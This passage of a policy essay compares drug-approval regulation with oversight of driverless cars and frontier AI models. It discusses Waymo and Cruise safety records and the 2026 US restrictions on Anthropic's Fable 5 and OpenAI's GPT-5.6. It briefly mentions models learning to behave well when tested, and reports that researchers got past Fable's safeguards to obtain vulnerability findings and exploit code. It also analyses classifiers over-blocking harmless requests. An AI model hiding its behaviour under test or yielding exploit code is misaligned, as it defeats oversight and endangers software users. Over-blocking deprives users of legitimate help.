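| Enforceability | Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of use | Developers can work abroad or hide a model from the regulator |

The definition of the product affects what regulators can learn from reports about it, as well as what needs approval. When thousands of patients take the same molecule, regulators can learn something about the drug from every report of a side effect, but a report about one version of an AI model may not apply to the next. Even the scope of a voluntary scheme has been hard to settle. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that the US government was close to finishing its framework for reviewing frontier models in late July 2026, but that it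 was still unclear what counted as one.

The second condition is the most important. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the first, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. In the second, people can't even complete the list. Banking regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule merely because somebody can imagine the end of the world. A regulator who can't estimate *p* or *H* can't apply the threshold formula or easily show afterwards that a decision was reasonable, and so is more exposed to blame than one who can point to a large trial.

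Enforcement may be more feasible than critics suggest. R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's warning that stopping people from training unlicensed frontier models would take "Orwellian" surveillance. But the largest training runs need huge data centers, and Carpenter and Ezell think the companies that own the computers could notice them. This works only while dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop. Smaller developers are already hard to cover, since many of them build on freely available models, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* points out. Drug regulation also has gaps. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008.

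Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. When the FDA began in 1906, it could act only against products already on sale, and better statistics and pharmacology later made its present methods possible. AI regulators could start with lighter rules and learn from them. The two researchers acknowledge the risk that a severe enough harm could occur before regulators have learned what they need to.

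### Why weak tests increase both errors

A poor test lets more dangerous models through, which people who want stricter rules sometimes treat as the main problem, and also produces more false alarms, which worry critics of regulation. Suppose a regulator examines 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. With a good test that identifies 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the regulator misses one dangerous model and blocks nine safe ones. With a weak test that identifies only 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, the regulator misses four and blocks 27.

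Suppose officials fear blame and insist on missing no more than one dangerous model. With the weak test, they can do this only by lowering the score at which they block a model. If scores for safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width, officials would have to block about 62 of the 90 safe models. Fear of blame therefore does the most harm when the evidence is poor. Better tests would reduce over-designation even if officials feared blame just as much.

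Tests of AI models can understate or overstate danger. Carpenter and Ezell mention that models may learn in training to behave well when tested, which would hide a danger. They also mention contamination, in which a model's training data includes the test questions. A model that has memorized the answers may look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Even when a test measures an ability accurately, officials can misjudge the harm, for example if criminals can already do the same thing with ordinary software.

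*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazard levels, similar to the categories for nuclear facilities, because AI has no agreed way to identify when a model becomes dangerous. A shared scale would make decisions more consistent, but not more accurate unless the tests used to assign the levels improved.

### The case for approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, a company would need the regulator's permission. The company would describe the model, estimate its future abilities and agree on measures to keep it secure. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met them. After training,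 the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would then set conditions for use.

This design answers some of Chilson's objections. Few companies can afford to train models above the threshold, so most start-ups would not face review. The regulator would also settle many questions during training, leaving only the final experiments to delay release. If the company would have spent that month on its own tests anyway, the review would not make users wait any longer.

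The aviation comparison is less one-sided than the proposal suggests. *Certified Safe* credits the system with keeping deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and the paper's publication. Castro cites the same agency as a warning because its safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The proposal also lists obstacles similar to those Carpenter and Ezell found. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete set of safety requirements for a frontier model or design experiments that reliably show whether it meets them. A threshold based on computing power might also catch many safe models.

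Requiring approval can also lead companies to learn how their products work, a benefit that Chilson's account of the drawbacks leaves out. People knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out, and the AI Now Institute thinks premarket review could do the same for AI. AI developers now choose their own tests and tend to favor red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The FDA instead agrees with a company beforehand on which outcomes will show whether a drug works.

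The two sides' proposals are surprisingly similar here. The AI Now Institute wants companies to prove that their systems work, and Chilson wants every safety evaluation to count the benefits that a delay would postpone. They would put the burden of proof in different places, but both proposals would give officials information about a system's benefits to weigh against its danger.

They also agree that regulators should focus on particular applications, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. That seems right for software that screens job applicants or reads scans. It is less helpful for the dangers that worried Hassett, because someone who asks a general-purpose model for help breaking into a network is not using a separate product that anyone would submit for approval.

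In early 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company limited how the Pentagon could use them. Castro argues that if the government had also controlled every model release, it could have held up the company's whole business during the dispute. A regulator with that power might make restriction errors deliberately rather than from fear of blame, and publishing better estimates of the benefits would not prevent them. Firm deadlines and the right to appeal to a court might help.

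### Models that can and cannot be withdrawn

Some AI models are much easier to withdraw than others. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can block a type of request or withdraw the model within hours. A developer can also release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run it on their own machines. People can copy the weights in seconds, as Koonin notes, and the developer can't get the copies back. A drug is in between, since a recall takes time and misses some of the pills but stops new sales.

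In the earlier example, a dangerous model did its harm evenly over two years. If the developer of a hosted model notices the problem and withdraws the model after one month, the harm is about 4 instead of 100. A fair regulator could then approve it at any risk below 86%. For released weights, the threshold would stay at 20%. Even if the exact figures differ, with a gap this large a single standard for both kinds of release would be much too strict for some hosted models or much too lenient for some released weights.

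Withdrawal has limits even for hosted models. It does not undo what users have already done with the model, such as stealing data or saving instructions for a weapon, and it cannot prevent harm that is sudden or goes unnoticed. If someone stole the weights, a hosted model would also become as hard to recall as one whose weights had been published. A drug that a company abandons in testing poses little danger, but an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole it.

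Chilson worries that approval would burden open-source developers most, because they often release their weights and can't afford teams of lawyers. But nobody can recall weights once they are released, so the case for checking these models beforehand is stronger. A regulator could reduce this conflict by exempting models no more capable than those already available. Blocking such a model would prevent little harm, because anyone who wanted the dangerous ability could already get it.

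### What carries over from drugs

The account of officials' incentives carries over best. An official who had to sign approvals for AI models would have the same reason as a drug reviewer to fear a visible disaster, and would usually have worse evidence to defend the decision. Tests that measure only danger would make the problem worse. This supports the critics' prediction that a permanent approval agency would over-designate, though it does not establish how large the effect would be.

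The FDA's record is a poor guide to how much people would lose if regulators delayed an AI model. They would lose little from a short delay to a model with close rivals, but a long delay to every leading model could set them back more than most delays to a single drug. Users and companies would notice many of these losses and complain, so officials would face pressure that drug regulators seldom faced before the AIDS protests. Losses in research and other work that takes years to bring benefits are the most likely to go uncounted.

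The critics' usual remedy, releasing products sooner and correcting mistakes afterwards, only partly applies to AI models. It suits a hosted model whose harms would be gradual and easy to detect, but not a model with a new dangerous ability whose weights are released, because released weights cannot be recalled.

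## Driverless cars, where both kinds of error can be counted

Regulators have better safety data on driverless cars than on any other AI product. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities, and state officials grant and suspend permits on known dates. Researchers can also measure both kinds of error in the same unit, injury crashes. If a fleet has fewer injury crashes per mile than the drivers it replaces, banning it adds injury crashes equal to the difference between the two rates multiplied by the miles the fleet would have driven. If the fleet's rate is higher, allowing it adds injury crashes.

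California grants permits in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then can apply to offer them to the public. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, cars of ordinary size must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). That is too little driving to show how often a car will hurt someone. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities studied by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Regulators therefore learn most about a car's safety after they approve it, much as Viscusi and Zeckhauser recommend for drugs.

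### An early estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, estimated how many lives might be lost by waiting for near-perfect driverless cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under 500 different sets of assumptions about the future.

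RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In the first, Americans can buy cars that are 10% safer in 2020. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles by 2060, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, and people adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles by 2070. They save 580,000 lives by that year, 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

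Early release saved more lives over the long run in every future that Kalra and Groves modeled, and in most of them over the short run too. Most of the gain comes from starting twenty years earlier, so that many more people are using the cars by the time they are very safe. The initial 10% advantage adds little because few people own the cars at first.

The result depends on assumptions supplied by the model's users. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, which documents the model, that these include how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, which are entered by users rather than predicted by the model. Users also supply figures such as how much people will drive and how much safer ordinary cars will become. The 520,000 deaths therefore follow from an assumed twenty-year delay and are not a forecast.

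The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. According to a passage of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), large safety gains "may be difficult prior to deployment." If companies could reach the same standard quickly with a small test fleet, far fewer people would die because of a strict rule. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* points out that the model also leaves out hacking. Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time, though RAND states that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

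### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has since produced the kind of evidence that Kalra and Groves lacked. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes per million miles with the company's estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
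| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, including 55 fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human figures from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same counties, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

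Some differences between the two groups remain. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and its cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver. But these problems are unlikely to account for a fivefold difference. For example, airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes were lower by the same 82%.

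The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 remaining crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

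The independent figure is also relevant to RAND's assumption about learning. Waymo's cars were already about five times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes, during roughly their first 50 million miles, a tiny fraction of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. A rule requiring cars to be 75% safer than people might therefore have caused a much shorter delay than the twenty years in RAND's example, provided it allowed a limited service in which the cars could learn. It would still have delayed any company that improved more slowly.

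### What the data can show about deaths

RAND's model counted deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about three deaths if humans had driven the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 17% chance of one death or none over that distance. Waymo therefore says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but doesn't show how large it is.

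Kalra and Paddock had warned about this problem in *Driving to Safety*, where they calculated that companies would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety. The 10% standard in *The Enemy of Good* is especially hard to check because it would take about 32 billion miles, more than 100 times as far as Waymo has driven. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 384 deaths and a fleet that was 10% safer about 346, which is close to the smallest gap that researchers could confidently distinguish from luck. A regulator who wants proof of such a small reduction in deaths would have to allow widespread use first. The same test for injury crashes would take only about 100 million miles.

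### California suspends Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over. After stopping, it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and traveled another 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The officials learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on October 13. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the material promptly. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, on the grounds that the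 cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers.

The DMV had evidence of one severe injury and of a fault that could occur again. *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) describes Cruise's other accidents as high-profile. The order contains no estimate of the injuries that might follow if people drove the miles Cruise's cars would have driven. Outsiders can't easily estimate them. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate. If Cruise's cars were no safer than human drivers, suspending them did not reduce safety. If they were safer, the suspension was a restriction error, but nobody can count the injuries it added without knowing how far the cars had driven.

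Public reaction followed the pattern that critics of the FDA describe. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu praised the DMV for restricting the cars, but criticized another state agency for allowing a large expansion of driverless services and again urged it to reverse its approval. Still, the suspension can be explained without fear of blame. A regulator that relies mostly on companies' reports has good reason to stop a company that withholds them, since it can no longer judge the risk.

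### California takes Waymo off the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused the rides. Waymo described more than a dozen such incidents in a federal recall report it filed in June, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

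On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely online. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesman said the repeated incursions posed an "imminent hazard" in places where construction crews were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident. It then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued service on ordinary streets.

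The 82% reduction in injury crashes does not show that this order banned cars much safer than people, because Waymo's analysis excludes freeways. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare them separately. The DMV knew that the cars had a specific fault, that construction workers were exposed to it and that the first attempt to fix it had failed. It did not have a comparably strong record of safe freeway driving to weigh against those facts.

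The DMV's public explanation concerned these dangers, not the crashes that riders might have on replacement trips. To estimate those crashes, an official would need to know how many freeway miles people would now drive themselves, and how often they and Waymo crash on freeways. As an invented example, suppose the ban shifts a million freeway miles a month from Waymo to human drivers, who have one injury crash per million miles, twice Waymo's rate. The ban would then add one injury crash every two months, and would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that, for instance by keeping Waymo's cars away from road crews. An agency could make the same comparison with real figures. It would also have to count riders who still take a Waymo but go by a longer route on city streets.

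By restricting only freeway driving, the DMV avoided the harm that stopping Waymo's whole service would have caused. Waymo estimated that it prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days when its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. Slightly more than half of the miles in its safety analysis are from California. On those figures, banning all its cars in the state for 30 days would lead to about two more serious-injury crashes, if human drivers covered the same distance.

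The widely shared video may have pushed officials to act, but they had already restricted Waymo after the incidents in May. Learning that a repair had not worked could also explain the November order. In both California cases, officials had to act to restrict cars that already had permission. Omission bias should have discouraged them, but visible danger seems to have mattered more.

### Why a regulator might stop a safer fleet

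A crash rate is an average over all miles, so it can be low even when every car in a driverless fleet shares a fault. If three cars running the same software drive into construction zones, the fault probably exists throughout the fleet, whereas one person doing so is little evidence about other drivers. Software updates can also create new faults that don't appear in the record of older versions. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, makes a similar point about Waymo's statistics in an interview reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A regulator can reasonably restrict driving in conditions where a known fault occurs, even when the fleet's average crash rate is excellent.

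An average can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen, who write about the safety of driverless cars, argue that fewer crashes overall are not enough if the cars drive negligently or shift danger onto vulnerable people. Waymo's record on city streets is good by this standard, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. On freeways, however, passengers would get much of the benefit, while construction crews would face the danger that worried the DMV.

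Losing public trust may also lead to deaths. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run, so the best standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In RAND's two futures, if a backlash reduced the lives saved by early release from 1.1 million to 200,000, early release would still save more lives on average than waiting unless the chance of a backlash was above 58%. If a stricter standard delayed the cars by only a few years, a much smaller risk of backlash would justify the delay.

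Cruise shows that such a loss of trust can last. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide after the suspension, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator might therefore be strict early on to protect the technology's future benefits, but an official who wanted only to avoid blame could give the same reason.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

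For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some judged driverless cars and others judged human drivers. To be accepted as often as human drivers, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk.

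Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, so Waymo would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one. The lower standard amounts to giving an injury in a driverless car's crash four or five times the weight of an injury in a human driver's crash. The average answer in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment implied a smaller, twofold weight, though the questions were different.

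Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the reasons in three experiments with 4,566 people, published in 2021 as *How safe is safe enough?* They found that people distrusted algorithms and considered themselves better-than-average drivers. People who think they drive better than average will see little benefit in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Some of them are right about their driving. If a careful driver crashes half as often as average, switching to a car that is 10% safer than average would nearly double their risk.

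That is a good reason for the careful driver not to buy the car, but a weaker reason to keep it from everyone else. Regulators also have a practical reason to require more than a small improvement. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that manufacturers might make cars only as safe as the rules require. But a regulator who adopted the public's standard would reject some cars that prevent many injuries. If cars had to be at least four times as safe as human drivers, a fleet that was twice as safe would stay off the road. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven, such a fleet would have prevented about 510 injury crashes.

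## What governments have done with frontier AI models

In 2026, officials had to make decisions about frontier models, none of which has a safety record like Waymo's. In June, the US government restricted the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, just after President Trump had signed an order that did not require companies to get permission to release a model.

### The order of June 2

The order that Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), mostly concerns hacking. The White House had planned to hold a signing ceremony for an earlier version in May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

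Under the order, several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model in development will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and one clause bars using the order to create a mandatory license.

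The order limits how long the government may have early access, but it sets no deadline for deciding on a designation. It doesn't require officials to give reasons or offer companies an appeal, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also assigns no one to estimate the losses a delay would cause. The order does address one kind of restriction error by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models to defend themselves.

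### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version under export controls, which let the government keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

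The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards. The information came from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

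Anthropic replied the same day that other public models could find the same flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in two weeks of testing, many less capable models found the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models.

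Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with official testers and computing power for their research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

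### The held-back launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to ensure its safeguards were adequate.

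OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 unnamed organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company suggested customers and the government gave feedback on them. The strongest version had not reached OpenAI's own critical level for cyberattacks. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but could not produce a working one. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who could use them.

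The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **What officials did** | Issued a binding directive | Made a request |
| **When** | Three days after release | Before release |
| **Reason** | National security, after a report of a way past Fable's safeguards | Security concerns about "Mythos-like" capability |
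| **Who went without** | All users | Everyone except about 20 organizations |
| **How long** | 18 days until officials lifted the controls | 13 days until general release |

### A review framework that stayed secret

In July CNBC reported that companies would need explicit government approval for the partners that get new models first (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But a White House official told CNBC that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

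The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*.

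Officials have good reasons to keep the test secret. Publishing it could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and it might give attackers ideas. But officials could publish how many models they have designated, how long each review took and how many restrictions they later lifted, without revealing anything about the test.

Secrecy can also increase approval errors. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported companies' worry that firms the government had not briefed would decline a review they knew little about. A dangerous model from one of those firms might then reach the public without any official having tested it. Outside testing may also have become harder. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped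 test Fable's safeguards before launch, would not get the two companies' new models to test.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. In December they agreed that by the end of 2026 each company would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when a committee of each company's board should also meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the commitments with deadlines involves estimating what users lose because of a restriction.

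### Who saw the losses

The critics' theory predicts that officials will end a restriction sooner when people can see the harm it does, but the restriction on GPT-5.6 ended sooner than the more visible Fable shutdown. The Fable shutdown affected a named company and took away a tool people were already using, and reporters covered the dispute from the first evening. The GPT-5.6 restriction had fewer identifiable losers, because people who had never tried the model could not know what they would have done with it.

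This is only weak evidence against the theory. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials since before the Fable shutdown, so their review had already begun. It had also planned two more weeks of its own testing before a general launch, so it is unclear how much of the 13 days officials added. The anger over Fable may have made officials hurry with GPT-5.6. The delay was also public, because OpenAI said openly that it was limiting the launch and who had asked it to.

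The shutdown also does not fit the prediction that officials find it hard to take away something people already use. The Commerce Department intervened within three days of Fable's release. As with driverless cars in California, a specific report of danger seems to have outweighed any reluctance to act.

Some of the loss continued after Fable came back. Anthropic says its new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding, which then go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless, because the company wanted a safety margin wide enough that someone who got slightly past the safeguards would still not reach anything dangerous. If 10 million people each made ten requests a day, and the change wrongly blocked one more request in a thousand, 100,000 more harmless requests would go to the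 weaker model each day. Each affected user would see a notice and lose a little time, but reporters would probably not cover it.

The threat of another shutdown gives Anthropic a reason to keep that margin wide. Blocking too much annoys some customers, but Anthropic could lose the whole product for weeks if someone finds another way past the safeguards. Officials can therefore make a company more cautious without ruling on any particular request, and the resulting restriction errors look like the company's own.

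### Was the Fable shutdown worth it?

The method used earlier to estimate the cost of a delay gives a rough idea of whether the shutdown was worthwhile. If 10 million people would have used Fable each day, and it was worth $0.50 a day more to each of them than the best alternative, the 19 days without it cost them $95 million. If attackers who got fully past the safeguards could do $10 billion of damage, the shutdown was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that damage by at least about one percentage point.

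Nobody outside the government can say whether it did. If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported technique gave attackers almost nothing new, so blocking it reduced the risk very little. But officials could reasonably have feared that one gap meant there were others, perhaps including one that would expose everything Mythos can do. Anthropic said no tester had found such a general method, but it expected that someone eventually would.

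Instead of shutting Fable down completely, officials could have left it running and given Anthropic a deadline to block the technique. If the deadline alone would have achieved 0.8 of the one percentage point, the shutdown added only 0.2 points, worth $20 million, and cost $95 million in lost use. A narrower order would probably have been better, unless the government had undisclosed evidence of a more serious weakness.

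The choice of legal tool explains part of the excess. The directive targeted foreign nationals and reached American users only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Officials either understood this and chose a total shutdown, or imposed a much larger restriction than they intended, a mistake that would have nothing to do with fear of blame.

### "No such permission is required or granted"

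When reporters learned that GPT-5.6 could go ahead, a White House official objected to the idea that the government had approved it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Scoop*, adding that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases.

This is legally correct, because the June order authorizes no license, but it is a less accurate description of what happened. OpenAI's first customers needed government clearance, and Quartz (2026) judged that the restriction went beyond the voluntary framework. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios' source. OpenAI also made its decision two weeks after the same department had forced a competitor's models offline, so it could hardly treat an official request as only advice.

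The statement disclaims responsibility for both the release of GPT-5.6 and the delay before it. If the model later helps someone attack a power grid, or if the delay stopped a hospital from fixing its software in time, officials can say the company made the choice. An official who never formally approves anything also avoids the risk Crout described at the FDA, of having his name permanently attached to a disaster.

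Calling a restriction voluntary can make officials more or less cautious, depending on which kind of blame it reduces by the larger proportion. In the earlier example, blame chances of 0.9 for an approval error and 0.3 for a restriction error gave a threshold of 7.7%. Suppose the voluntary label cuts those chances to 0.6 and 0.05. The threshold falls to 2%, and the official becomes more cautious. If it cuts them to 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the threshold rises to about 14%, and the official becomes less cautious.

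The first possibility seems more likely. After a disaster, investigators would quickly find that CAISI had tested the model and that officials had met with the company, so the disclaimer would give little protection. No one would investigate an unnecessary delay, and the official could say that the company had agreed to it. But that excuse works only if the company keeps quiet, and OpenAI said from the start that it was acting at the government's request.

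### Caution, politics, retaliation or improvisation

The case that the restrictions were sound caution is stronger than critics acknowledge. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A model with those abilities was new, the warning came from a serious source, and both restrictions were short. Limiting access can also give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. That lead may have been brief, since on July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to the CNBC report.

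An official who restricts a model to learn about it should lift the restriction when the results arrive. The government did lift the controls on Fable after two weeks of joint testing and a repair. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is harder to tell what the repair changed. The settlement also included the company's promises about future models, which did nothing to make Fable safer. This suggests that the government was bargaining as well as learning.

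Political pressure could have pushed officials either way. The canceled ceremony in May showed that the industry could stop even a voluntary scheme, at least for a while, so restricting a popular model might have hurt an official's career. After Moonshot's announcement, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that the country could lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules.

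Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspects retaliation. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that companies that decline the supposedly voluntary tests can expect punishment. Anthropic had given the administration reasons to be hostile. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk during their dispute over using its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

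Retaliation cannot explain why officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with them. It might explain why Anthropic received a binding order with no written details while OpenAI received a request and two weeks of meetings. But Fable was also already public, someone had reported a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic had apparently refused the gentler option. To tell how much the quarrel mattered, we would need to see how officials treated a cooperative company with the same problem.

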